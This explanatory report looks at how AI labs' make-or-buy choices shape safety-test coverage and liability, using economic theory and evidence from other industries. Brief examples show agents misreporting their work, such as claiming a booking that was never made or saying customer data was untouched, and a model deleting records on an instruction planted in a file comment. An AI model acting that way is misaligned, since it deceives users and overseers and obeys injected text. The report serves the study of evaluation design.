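# How make-or-buy decisions at AI labs affect the coverage of safety evaluations and who answers for failures

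## What AI labs buy and what their safety tests cover

A make-or-buy decision is a firm's choice between making something itself and getting it from another firm. AI companies face this choice for models, computing power, training data and safety software, and few of them build everything themselves. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 13,000 public documents from the past four years and used them to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, regulate or compete with one another. The true network is bigger, because companies keep many deals private and the search began from 36 large model developers.

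A component is any part of an AI product that a company can either buy or build. Its supplier is the company that made it, and its integrator is the company that puts it into a product and offers that product to users. Many companies are both suppliers and integrators. The split matters for safety because a company can most easily test the parts it has, but users interact with the whole product.

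### One product, five parts

A small company might sell a coding assistant. When a programmer types "fix the login bug", the assistant reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back.

The bottom layer is a base model, a neural network that has learned from enormous amounts of text. Its learned parameters are called weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so our small company will almost certainly get this part from someone else. Further training then adapts the model to a job, for instance by rewarding it when its code passes a test. Specialist firms sell this training as a service, according to the survey of who does what in AI supply chains in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Hosting means running the model on computers,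 which are usually rented from a cloud company.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Without one, the model can write a command but cannot run it. Ready-made harnesses are easy to find, and Modular's *agent harnesses* lists several for coding, some of them open source. The last part is the safety filters, separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. A company could buy all five parts and own little besides the brand and the software that connects them.

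### Three ways to use another company's model

The first way is to license the model. The integrator's software sends requests to the supplier's servers and receives answers through an interface called an API, while the supplier keeps the weights. Some suppliers also offer further training on these terms. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the supplier provides the base model and the computing, and the integrator provides its data. Improvements and safety fixes can reach the product with no work by the integrator, but the model may also change after the integrator has tested it. The contract determines how much warning the integrator gets.

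A licensee sees little of the supplier's work behind the API. It does not see the training data, and it may not know what standing instructions, or "system prompts", the supplier has placed ahead of its own, because each organisation in the chain sees only the prompt it added (*Position is Power*, 2025). It does get published test results, usually in a system card or model card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. These reports leave out a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found an average of about 41. Developers often published too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat their tests. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions can score well without having the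 ability being tested. A big customer may negotiate for more information, though outsiders would seldom hear of it.

The second way is to download an open-weight model and modify it. The integrator holds the weights, so it can run any test as often as it likes, and the supplier can't change its copy. To get the supplier's updates, the integrator has to move to a newer release and repeat its own training.

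A model's weights do not include a record of how it was trained. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how developers had trained the base model. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average. Twenty-three of them gave the size of the training data, two gave its mix of languages and none provided the training code. Disclosure is not steadily improving either. DeepSeek's releases, for example, scored 6 three times in a row, then 5, 4 and 3. These scores measure what developers documented, so a low score does not prove that training was careless. The other 14 releases, which were fully open, averaged 16, partly because the auditors used access to code and data to define that group.

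A downloaded model also comes without the filters and account bans that its developer uses in its own products, though it keeps its training to refuse some requests. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it called the accompanying report a "model card, rather than a system card", because other companies would build the systems. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

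Distillation, the third way, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The integrator writes a set of prompts, sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher"), collects the answers and trains its own "student" to reproduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples. The integrator ends up with the student's weights and its own records of the distillation, but it receives only text from the teacher's maker. The maker's safety tests were run on a different network, and the maker will not supply updates for the student. The integrator also cannot tell whether a refusal in its data came from the teacher's weights or from a filter in front of them. As Hopkins and colleagues explain, outputs carry no reliable mark of the model that produced them, so it is hard to trace a student back to its teacher, and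 the teacher's maker may not know that its model was used.

In practice, companies mix these approaches. For example, a student model has to start from some network, which may be an open-weight model. The integrators examined later are Microsoft, Cursor (which makes the coding model Composer 2), Apple and xAI (which makes the Grok chatbot).

### What a safety evaluation tests

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and grading the output. Safety evaluations test for harm, and there are several kinds.

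Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious damage if that person got past its refusals. OpenAI tested its larger open-weight model on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and the ability to improve AI itself. It then trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks, to imitate what an attacker might do after downloading it. OpenAI concluded that even these versions fell short of its threshold for "High" capability.

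Refusal tests measure whether a model will comply with requests it should turn down. The tester sends such requests and counts how often the model refuses, with and without "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Red-teaming is more open-ended, because people or automated attackers search for failures and change tactics as they learn. This makes it good at finding unexpected failures, but poor at proving that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the make-up of the team, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the factors that can change the result.

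The most informative tests of a coding assistant let the model act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, meaning everything the system wrote and did, from the outcome. A travel-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, a coding assistant can say it left the customer's data alone when it didn't, so the tester has to check. Repetition also matters. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). By the same calculation, an assistant that stays within its permissions in 99% of independent trials has about a 37% chance of doing so for a hundred tasks in a row, a number programmers reach quickly.

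After release, testing continues as monitoring, which uses logs, automated misuse detectors and users' complaints. Who can monitor a model depends on who runs it. A supplier can see the requests sent to a licensed model that it hosts, but not those sent to a model that the customer has downloaded.

All but the last of these can target either the model or the product, and the results differ. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that most safety evaluations test the model, using isolated prompts and responses. But a model that refuses to delete records when a tester asks directly may still delete them when the instruction appears in a comment in a file supplied by the harness. Even a small difference in set-up can matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*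 (2026) reports that access to web search alone affects a model's output.

This confusion also arises when a developer assesses its own model. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for using its model inside the company, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

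*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses a hypothetical workplace chatbot to argue that testing only the finished product is not enough. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a purchased classifier labels the result a mental-health crisis, and an open-weight model writes the crisis response. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each part did roughly what its maker intended. The paper argues that a product test might catch this failure but often would not show which part caused it, and would miss failures that occur only under conditions nobody thought to try. It relies on reasoning and constructed examples, so it does not estimate how often such failures happen.

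### Evaluation coverage

Evaluation coverage is the share of a deployed product's components, connections and uses that its safety tests examined. The simplest way to see it is to list each part alongside its tests. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends this kind of mapping because it shows which parts have tests, where tests are missing and which organisation is responsible.

Suppose the small company downloaded an open-weight model, trained it further on code, rented hosting, wrote its own harness and bought a filter. The grid below shows who could be expected to run each test. "Open" means that the supplier and the integrator might both leave the test undone. The grid is illustrative and fairly generous to the integrator.

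| Part | Dangerous capabilities | Refusals and red-teaming | Acting through tools | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model as released | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier, in its own harness | n/a |
| Model after further training | **Open** | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator |
| Hosting | n/a | **Open** | n/a | **Open** |
| Harness | **Open** | **Open** | Integrator | Integrator |
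| Safety filter | n/a | Filter's maker, with other models | **Open** | Integrator |
| Finished product | **Open** | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator |

Twenty cells apply and seven are open, so if nobody fills those seven, coverage is 13 out of 20, or 65%. That figure is misleading because it counts all cells equally, though some matter more than others. The first column shows that the only dangerous-capability test in the grid is on the base model, which no customer uses in that form. The cells are also not independent, since a single dangerous-capability test on the finished product would largely fill three of them.

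The open cells have ordinary causes. The supplier tested the model it released, and the integrator may assume the result still holds after more training. OpenAI's tests of deliberately dangerous versions cover part of that gap, though OpenAI could not know what tools an integrator would later attach. A hosting company may compress a model to run on cheaper chips without anyone repeating the refusal tests on the compressed version. The hosting company also sees the traffic but does not know what normal use of the product looks like. A request that the model would refuse in a chat window may reach it as a late step in a repair job. The filter's maker may have tuned it on conversation, but this product outputs commands.

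Other arrangements leave different gaps. If the integrator licenses a model and leaves it unmodified, the second row does not apply and the supplier can share the monitoring. If the model is distilled, the first row has no supplier entries, because the supplier never tested the student model. Buying can also fill cells that would otherwise stay empty, since a small software firm is unlikely to employ biosecurity experts and a large supplier's test serves all its customers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that developers can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably at the model level than by asking each product maker to add its own protection.

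### Three meanings of accountability

Now suppose the assistant deletes a customer's database. "Who is accountable?" could mean three things.

Asking who answers for a failure could mean asking who had a duty to test for it before release. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives different obligations to providers of general-purpose models, providers of the systems that contain them, and deployers. It could also mean asking who must report the incident, and to whom. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, includes such requirements. Or it could mean asking who is liable, that is, who must compensate the customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to makers of defective components and software.

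Each of the three can end up with a different company. Hopkins and colleagues draw on the problem of "many hands", an older worry that in computerised societies so many people contribute to a failure that blame shifts from one to the next or disappears. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, found the same difficulty in products built on other companies' models, where "no single entity bears clear responsibility". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues against putting the whole burden on one company, because that company would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The customer with the missing database will report it to the integrator. If the fault lies in the base model, other integrators' customers are exposed to it too. The supplier is best placed to warn them, but it may hear about the incident only if the integrator passes it on.

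## What the economics of make-or-buy predicts about safety testing

The integrator's contract with the supplier and what each company stands to lose both affect whether anyone looked for the fault before release and whether the integrator tells the supplier about the deleted database. Economists have studied deals like this since the 1930s, mostly those involving factories, coal and prisons. Their theories apply fairly well to AI models, with a few exceptions that matter for safety.

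### From Coase to Williamson

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that companies organise production internally because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. A long contract reduces negotiation, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer can specify in advance, so it describes the service in general terms and leaves the details for later. When the buyer settles those details by giving orders, Coase calls the relationship a firm. Managers make more mistakes as a firm takes on more tasks, so it stops growing when organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it.

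A contract for a hosted model also leaves details for later, but here the supplier often settles them, including when to change the model. A company that trains its own model can tell its staff to hold an update until the tests are finished.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, developed Coase's idea into what economists now call transaction cost economics. He explained which purchases would be costly, which Coase had not done. He counted the costs of drafting and negotiating a contract and the costs that arise after signing. If a contract calls for x but events show that the parties should have done y, they can haggle over who pays for the change or carry on with a contract that no longer fits. Williamson predicted the size of these costs from three features of a purchase.

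Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value outside one trading relationship. Our small company's engineers have spent a year learning one model's quirks and writing instructions that suit it. Hopkins and colleagues note that applications built around a model's idiosyncrasies can be expensive to move to another. Ten suppliers might have competed for the original contract, but only one is a realistic choice at renewal, so the company is in a poor position to demand more safety information. Safety results are specific assets too, because the company can reuse its test questions on a new model but must run the tests again. If it expects to switch soon, it has less reason to test the current model deeply.

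Companies can choose how specific their investments are to one supplier. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) points out that a buyer can redesign a product to depend less on one supplier if it accepts some loss in performance. For an AI product, that could mean building a harness that works with several models but doesn't take full advantage of any of them.

The second feature is uncertainty, since nobody can list in advance every jailbreak, model update or new tool that will require another round of tests. This hardly matters when the investments are generic, because an unhappy buyer can switch suppliers. Once the buyer has tied itself to one supplier, however, the two have to negotiate over each surprise. For example, if the contract covers refusal tests in a chat window and the integrator then lets the model edit files, the supplier has no obligation to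 test the file editing, and the integrator may not know how.

The third factor, frequency, determines how elaborate an arrangement for overseeing the purchases is justified. A company that takes a new model from the same supplier every few months might reasonably pay for a joint testing team. For occasional purchases, Williamson expected the buyer and supplier to bring in a third party instead, as builders and their clients do when they let an architect settle what the contract requires. An outside evaluator could fill that role when a company buys a model.

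If specificity and uncertainty are both high and the purchases recur, Williamson predicts a long-term partnership or, at the extreme, vertical integration, where one company owns both stages of production. By his 2009 lecture, researchers had tested the theory more than 800 times, with broadly favourable results. Most of these studies test whether companies integrate where the theory predicts they will, not whether their products are safer.

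Williamson also assumed that some people will mislead their trading partners when they benefit from it. He called this opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile", and conceded in *Opportunism and its critics* (1993) that the assumption had proved controversial. In safety testing, a supplier could publish only its flattering results, or an integrator could hide misuse to keep its account. Williamson also held that incomplete contracts would cause no trouble between honest parties, since they could promise to do whatever turned out to be best. That seems too strong for safety testing, because two honest companies can each believe that the other ran the test.

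### Who should do the measuring

If both companies want the model tested, the cheapest arrangement depends on what they are looking for. In *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, Barzel (1982) considered shoppers buying oranges for juice. The skin hides the juice, so shoppers pick through a mixed bin, and several may inspect the same orange. If the grocer sorts the oranges first, each one needs only one inspection, so competition should push sellers to do the measuring.

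But buyers may want different things from the same good. In lecture notes on Barzel's article, Maloney (2004) says that repeated checks are wasteful for qualities that all buyers care about and efficient for qualities specific to each buyer. By that rule, the supplier should test once whether the model helps with biological weapons, and each integrator should test how the model behaves in its own harness.

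Quality is sometimes cheapest to measure during use. A carmaker lets drivers discover defects and offers a warranty, which also spares buyers from inspecting several cars before choosing one. Barzel observes that warranties are routine for new cars but not for used ones, apparently because the seller of a new car can check a buyer's complaint cheaply. A hosted model is more like a new car, since the supplier may have logs of what happened. If an integrator has downloaded a model and trained it further, the supplier cannot easily tell whether the fault came from its own work or the integrator's. On this reasoning, suppliers should be more willing to accept responsibility for models they host.

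The shoppers in Barzel's example drink the juice themselves, so they will notice if it is bad and stop buying from that grocer. This feedback is weaker when an AI product injures someone who is neither its buyer nor its seller, so there may be too little measurement no matter who does it.

An integrator also needs to know enough to test what it bought. *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) studied aircraft engine control systems and concluded that companies making such products need to know more than their own production requires, because the technologies they combine improve at different speeds and the components interact in ways nobody predicted. A companion paper, *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (2001), criticises the common assumption that a company which stops making a part can also stop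 understanding it.

Both reasons apply to AI products, arguably with more force. A new model may arrive before the integrator has rewritten its filters, and it may use a permission that the old model did not. An integrator that bought a model to avoid hiring people who understand models lacks the staff it needs to test the connection.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

A contract can require 200 hours of red-teaming, but it can't easily require the testers to be inventive. They could spend all 200 hours on jailbreaks that stopped working last year. Thorough testing is therefore a good example of a quality that is hard to specify in a contract, which is the focus of *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997). They consider whether a government should run its own prisons or pay a contractor to do it. Here, the integrator corresponds to the government, an outside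 model supplier to the contractor, and the head of an in-house model team to the warden of a government-run prison.

An incomplete contract is one that cannot specify what each side must do in every circumstance that matters. In the gaps, whoever owns the asset decides. Hart and colleagues let the provider, whether contractor or warden, put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The buyer's benefit B and the provider's cost C are then

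B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved by cost-cutting, b(e) is the resulting loss of quality, and β(i) is the value of the improvements minus their cost. Each unit of effort costs the provider 1. Both sides can see what has happened, but neither can prove it to a court, so the contract cannot tie rewards or penalties to it.

An independent contractor owns the asset and can cut costs without asking. It keeps all of c(e), and the buyer suffers all of b(e). To be paid for an improvement, though, the contractor has to negotiate, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor chooses e and i to maximise

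c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

An in-house manager needs the owner's approval for both kinds of change, so the bargaining is over the net gain, including any loss of quality. The manager is also partly replaceable. If the owner could get a fraction 1 − λ of the gain with someone else in the job, only the remaining λ is open to bargaining, and the manager gets half of that:

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

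Setting the slopes to zero gives the conditions below, where a prime mark means the extra gain from one more unit of effort. Returns diminish, so anyone who receives a smaller share of the gain puts in less effort.

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both sides together | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Independent contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| In-house manager | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

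The contractor cuts costs too much, because its condition does not include b′. It also improves quality too little. The in-house manager does too little of both, and improves quality less than the contractor does unless λ = 1. Costs are always lower with the contractor, but quality can be higher or lower.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model developer can spend 4 units of effort to find a way to skip some tests, which saves 10 and makes the product less safe by 8. The two sides together lose 2. An outside supplier would still do it, because it keeps the 10 and spends only 4. An in-house manager would not, because the net gain before effort is 2 and the manager would get at most half of it. Now suppose that another 4 units of effort would produce a better test, worth 12 to the buyer. The supplier would get 6 and develop it, but a manager with λ = ½ would get only 3 and would not.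 Across both decisions, the supplier creates a surplus of 6 and the replaceable manager creates none. A manager whom nobody could replace would develop the better test and keep running the old ones, for a surplus of 8.

According to Hart and colleagues, in-house provision is best when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either improvements matter little or the staff have good incentives to make them. The case for outside suppliers gets much stronger if customers can judge quality and switch suppliers. With perfect competition at every level of quality, a supplier that lowers quality to save money has to accept a lower price, and private supply produces the best outcome. AI suppliers compete, but they often publish too little for outsiders to repeat their safety tests, as the previous section described.

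Two of Hart and colleagues' assumptions fit safety testing badly, and both problems make outside supply look worse. They rule out cost cuts that destroy more value than they save, but skipping a safety test could easily do that. They also assume that the buyer can see the cut. A buyer that knew about an unusually harmful cut could pay the supplier to undo it, but it can't negotiate over a cut it has never heard about.

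A third assumption, that the owner cares about all of the harm b(e), works in the other direction. It holds for the government in the main version of their theory, because the government represents the public. A company that owns its model may bear only a fraction s of the harm. The in-house condition for cutting costs then becomes (λ/2)[c′(e) − s·b′(e)] = 1. As s approaches zero, requiring the owner's approval stops protecting anyone, because the owner would be happy to approve the shortcut.

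### How much testing the harm pays for

This example uses hypothetical numbers to show how far testing falls when a company bears only part of the harm. A fault would cause harm H = 100, and a unit of testing costs k = 1. If total testing effort is X, testing misses the fault with probability e^(−X), so each extra unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

A sole owner that bears all the harm minimises 100e^(−X) + X. It stops testing when one more unit would reduce expected harm by 1. At that point 100e^(−X) = 1, so the fault escapes 1% of the time.

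Suppose two firms each bear half the harm. Each compares the cost of another unit of testing with its own benefit, 50e^(−X), and they stop when the escape probability falls to 2%. If each firm bears a tenth, they stop at 10%. In general, the escape probability is k/(sH), where s is the share of harm that each firm bears.

| Share of harm borne by each firm | Fault escapes | Total testing | Expected harm plus testing |
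|---|---|---|---|
| All (one firm) | 1% | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Half | 2% | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| A tenth | 10% | 2.3 | 12.3 |

Sharing the harm between two firms raises the total cost by only about 5%, but sharing it among ten more than doubles the cost. The equations determine only the total amount of testing, so one firm might do all of it while the other does none, and each would prefer to be the one that does none.

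This result depends mainly on how much of the harm the testing firm bears, rather than on the number of firms. If the shares are unequal, the firm with the largest share does the testing and the rest rely on it. A sole owner that bears only a tenth of the harm, because the rest falls on strangers, also stops testing at an escape rate of 10%. That is five times the rate for two separate companies that bear all the harm between them. Skill also matters, since a company new to model testing, with k = 3, stops at 3% even when it owns everything and bears all the harm.

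Now suppose the supplier sells the same model to 20 integrators instead of one. Each integrator's product could cause harm of 100, and the supplier bears half of it. Each unit of testing now protects all 20 products, so the supplier keeps testing until 20 × 50 × e^(−X) = 1. That leaves an escape probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the probability for a company that builds alone. If both are equally good at testing, the supplier tests more than a lone builder that bears all its own harm whenever the supplier's share of the harm times its number of customers exceeds one. This is the best argument for buying, but it requires the supplier's results to remain valid in all 20 products.

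Using one supplier also means that a fault it misses reaches every product at once. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, which they say may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers. In the illustration, expected harm is still far lower with one careful supplier than with 20 separate builders, but the rare failure is much bigger.

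The last case adds a second possible fault, also with harm of 100, in the connection between the model and the rest of the product. Only the integrator can find it. A company that builds everything and bears all the harm leaves a 1% chance of a fault in the model and a 1% chance in the connection. An integrator that buys from the 20-customer supplier and bears half the harm gets a model with a 0.1% chance of a fault but leaves a 2% chance in the connection. The totals are nearly equal, at about 2.0% and 2.1%, but the buyer's product needs less than half as much testing (about 4.3 units, including its share of the supplier's work, against 9.2).

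The tie in risk between the built and bought products depends on the integrator understanding the model. If it understands the model so poorly that testing the connection costs three times as much, testing misses the connection fault 6% of the time. The bought product is then about three times as risky as the built one, even though the supplier's own testing is excellent.

Another argument for buying, which the arithmetic leaves out, is that an in-house test team usually works for the same boss as the people who want to launch. Williamson thought that buying from outside preserves strong incentives and limits the distortions of bureaucracy. In his Nobel lecture, he explained why a company can't get the same result by acquiring its supplier and promising to leave it alone. The acquired team might promise to take "due care", but lapses come to light late and are hard to prove. An integrator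 can be candid about someone else's model because it has no pride invested in it and can decline to use it, but that candour probably fades as its own product comes to depend on the model. An outside evaluator may stay candid longer, unless it needs the developer's next contract.

### When the work moves and the responsibility stays

In the illustration, a firm that bears harm can always pay for more testing, but in practice one company may do the work while another has to answer for it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) build a theory on this split in *Redrawing the AI Map*. Their theory is about specialist AI firms that let a general-purpose agent handle the customer and offer their own software as a tool the agent can call. This moves the boundary of the task, but the boundary of accountability, meaning where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit, may stay where it was. For example,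 a lawyer who files a brief remains responsible for it, whichever system found the citations.

Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to buy more of their components as connecting systems becomes cheaper, with a smaller increase where outputs are expensive to verify or responsibility cannot be transferred. A company making an accounting product might buy document extraction, where mistakes are easy to spot, but keep control of the audit conclusion.

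The numbers above give some support to the part about verification. Suppose the supplier does the work but the integrator bears all 100 of the harm. If the integrator can check the result at k = 1, the fault escapes 1% of the time, the same as if it had built the model itself, so separating work from responsibility doesn't make escape more likely. If checking costs the integrator ten times as much, the escape probability rises to 10%. The supplier could have tested cheaply, but it had no reason to because it bears none of the harm.

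The prediction about what companies will do is shakier. Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to keep control where accountability requires it, but also allow for "boundary misconfiguration", in which a company hands over something it should have kept. Unless verification cost and responsibility are measured beforehand, the theory can fit either choice. Hydari and Muzaffar support it with worked illustrations from areas such as auditing, law and medicine rather than with data, and they accept that it explains little where accountability is institutionally weak. Auditors have to sign their reports, but for many AI products no one has to sign a statement that the whole product is safe.

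Their idea of "rule debt" is more immediately useful. When a company writes "escalate claims above this amount" into an agent's instructions, it sets a policy that may have no owner, version history or test record. These instructions are part of the harness, and the model's supplier has probably never seen them.

### Five predictions

The cases can test the following predictions, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

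1. Companies will move towards long-term partnership, ownership or in-house models as their products become more dependent on one supplier's model. A company that stays deeply dependent for years on ordinary commercial terms would count against this, as would one that builds its own model while it could still switch suppliers easily.

2. Models from suppliers with many customers will have more thorough tests for dangers common to all users, such as help with weapons, than models that integrators build for themselves. If an integrator replaces a bought model with its own and publishes equal or better tests of this kind, the prediction fails for that case.

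3. In products that combine several companies' work, the missing tests will be mostly in the modified model, the harness and the connections between parts, with fewer missing for the original model. Finding the same gaps just as often in products built by one company would suggest that buying is not the cause.

4. Integrators that keep their own expertise in models will test bought components better than integrators that do not, even under similar contracts. If expertise makes no visible difference, then access or incentives must matter more.

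5. Bringing a model in-house will improve safety testing only where the company bears much of the harm, or where customers or regulators can see the quality of its tests. A clear improvement after a move in-house, with no change in any of these, would refute this and strengthen the case for ownership itself.

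## Vertical integration and safety in other industries

Most of the evidence on whether owning a supplier improves quality comes from ordinary goods and services. The most convincing study follows fishing boats in Peru before and after a factory bought them. Other researchers have compared hospitals, cars and drug plants, and an experiment in India changed who chose and paid the inspectors. Boeing merits more detail because it sold the factory that makes its fuselages, had serious problems and then bought the factory back.

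### Fishing boats before and after a takeover

Fishmeal is a powder made from cooked fish and used mostly as animal feed. Peru supplies about 30% of the world's exports. Meal with more protein sells for more, and the protein content depends heavily on how fresh the fish are when they reach the factory. Their freshness is largely up to the boat's captain, who decides how much ice to bring, how tightly to pack the fish and how long to stay out. Ice takes up space, so a captain who wants fresher fish has to bring back fewer of them.

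Factories can weigh a catch but can't easily measure its freshness. A chemical test exists, but managers in the industry considered it too slow and expensive, and fish lose value while waiting for the result. Factories typically pay independent boats by weight, which rewards captains for filling the boat with fish instead of carrying ice to keep the catch fresh.

*Vertical Integration, Supplier Behavior, and Quality Upgrading among Exporters* (Hansman, Hjort and colleagues, 2020) covers 37 Peruvian fishmeal companies and their 94 factories from 2009 to 2016. Peru's regulator records each delivery, each factory's monthly output by grade and each boat's GPS position. Companies can't see the GPS data for boats they don't own, so the researchers had information about independent suppliers that the buyers lacked.

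Companies that relied more on their own boats made better fishmeal, but this may be because well-run companies do both. Hansman and colleagues therefore looked for changes in the price premium for high-grade meal that no Peruvian company controlled. The other leading exporting countries specialise in high-grade meal and limit how much fish can be caught, so the premium changes when those limits do. Peruvian companies bought boats when the premium rose, and those with the most room to improve their quality responded most strongly. They did not buy boats when fishmeal prices rose in general, which suggests they wanted better fish and not just more of it.

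Ownership also changed how captains worked. Fishmeal companies bought boats from independent owners 103 times and sold boats to them 32 times, so the researchers could compare the same boat delivering to the same factory under both kinds of ownership. Boats delivered less fish, but fresher fish, when the factory's company owned them. The researchers inferred freshness from the boats' movements.

The right to give orders, which Coase thought was the essence of a firm, probably accounts for some of the difference. One industry executive described requiring captains to unload within 24 hours of the catch once the company owned their boats. Training probably doesn't explain the difference, because a captain who had learned better methods could have used them for every customer. Company-owned boats made about 10% of their deliveries to other companies, and on those trips they behaved like independent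 boats. Pay cannot be the whole explanation either. Many companies paid their own crews a mostly fixed wage, which removes the reward for overfilling the boat, but the crews generally earned the same whichever company received the fish.

Factories that bought repeatedly from the same independent boat did not get fresher fish as a result, so a long relationship did not substitute for owning the boat.

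The finished product improved too. To check that ownership was the cause, Hansman and colleagues looked at cases where bad weather or local shortages of independent boats forced factories to rely more on their own fleets, and found that quality rose. The managing director of Pesquera Diamante, Peru's third-largest fishmeal company, said that about 80% of its output was high quality and guessed that the figure would be 95% if all its fish came from its own boats.

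This is good evidence that ownership can improve a quality that buyers cannot see. It is weaker evidence about safety, because fishmeal companies have a strong reason to use their control well: a laboratory can measure the protein in the finished meal, and customers pay for it. A company that owns an AI model has the same control, but its customers can't look up a safety grade and pay accordingly. It might use that control to release the model sooner.

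Independent captains, however, brought in more fish than captains of company-owned boats, and Hansman and colleagues concluded that independent captains are often the efficient choice for a company that wants volume.

### Hospital cleaners, car parts and drug plants

Health researchers have found a similar pattern in hospital cleaning, where poor quality can kill. MRSA is a bacterium that resists many antibiotics and spreads in hospitals. *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) compared 126 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, between 2010 and 2014. Of these, 51 hired contractors and 75 employed their own cleaners.

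The trusts that used contractors had more MRSA infections per day that patients spent in hospital. Their patients rated the wards as less clean, and their staff rated handwashing facilities as less available. They also spent less on cleaning and had fewer cleaners per bed. Toffolutti and colleagues point out that the savings do not include the cost of treating the extra infections. This closely resembles the cost-cutting that Hart and colleagues predicted, in which a contractor keeps the savings and others bear the harm.

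But the title claims more than the comparison can support. Trusts were not assigned to use contractors at random, and a trust short of money might both hire a contractor and have crowded wards, which spread infection however well they are cleaned. The University of Oxford also notes in its summary of the research that the team had no data on staff turnover or recruitment, so it could not examine why standards might be lower.

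The remedy also depends on whether the infections came from having too few cleaners or from contractors' staff cleaning less carefully. A trust could address a shortage while keeping its contractor by writing a minimum number of cleaners into the contract, since anyone can count them. That would not help if the staff cleaned less carefully. AI companies face the same question when a supplier's safety testing seems inadequate.

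Novak and Stern (2007), in *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?*, used detailed data on luxury cars and found that the more of its own parts a manufacturer made, the worse it performed at first and the more it improved later. An outside specialist may have technology that the carmaker lacks, while a carmaker that makes its own parts can learn from the work. In line with this, the size of these effects depended on the manufacturer's existing capabilities, its access to leading outside suppliers, and how much there was to learn over the product's life.

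Carmakers presumably buy the parts where suppliers are ahead, so some of the initial advantage may come from choosing well rather than from buying itself. The study also measured overall performance, which includes more than safety.

If the same pattern holds for AI, a company that replaces a bought model with its own should expect its safety work to be worse at first. It may not have time to catch up, because a new AI model may replace the old one within months, whereas a car stays in production for years. The company then benefits from what it learned only if the people, tests and records carry over to the next model.

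Quality can vary between plants with the same owner. Gray, Roth and Leiblein (2011), in *Quality Risk in Offshore Manufacturing*, matched 30 pairs of drug plants, each pair owned by one company, with one plant on the US mainland and the other in Puerto Rico. The researchers used US Food and Drug Administration inspection records to estimate the risk that a plant would break the rules for good manufacturing. The Puerto Rican plants were riskier on average, even though they had the same regulator as the mainland plants. The researchers explained the difference by arguing that knowledge about production is hard to transfer between distant sites.

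Thirty pairs is a small sample, and a failed inspection does not mean a patient received a bad drug. Still, the result is a useful warning for a company that hopes to fix a supplier's quality by buying the supplier. After the purchase, the same people may still work in the same distant building and keep their old habits.

The evidence from airlines is more favorable to integration. Hansman and colleagues cite earlier research by Forbes and Lederman, who found fewer delays and cancellations on routes that airlines ran themselves than on those they contracted out. However, delays are easy to measure, and airlines soon hear about them from passengers.

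### When the company under inspection hires the inspector

A company that doubts its own tests or its supplier's can use an outside evaluator, but somebody has to choose and pay that evaluator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested how much it matters who does so.

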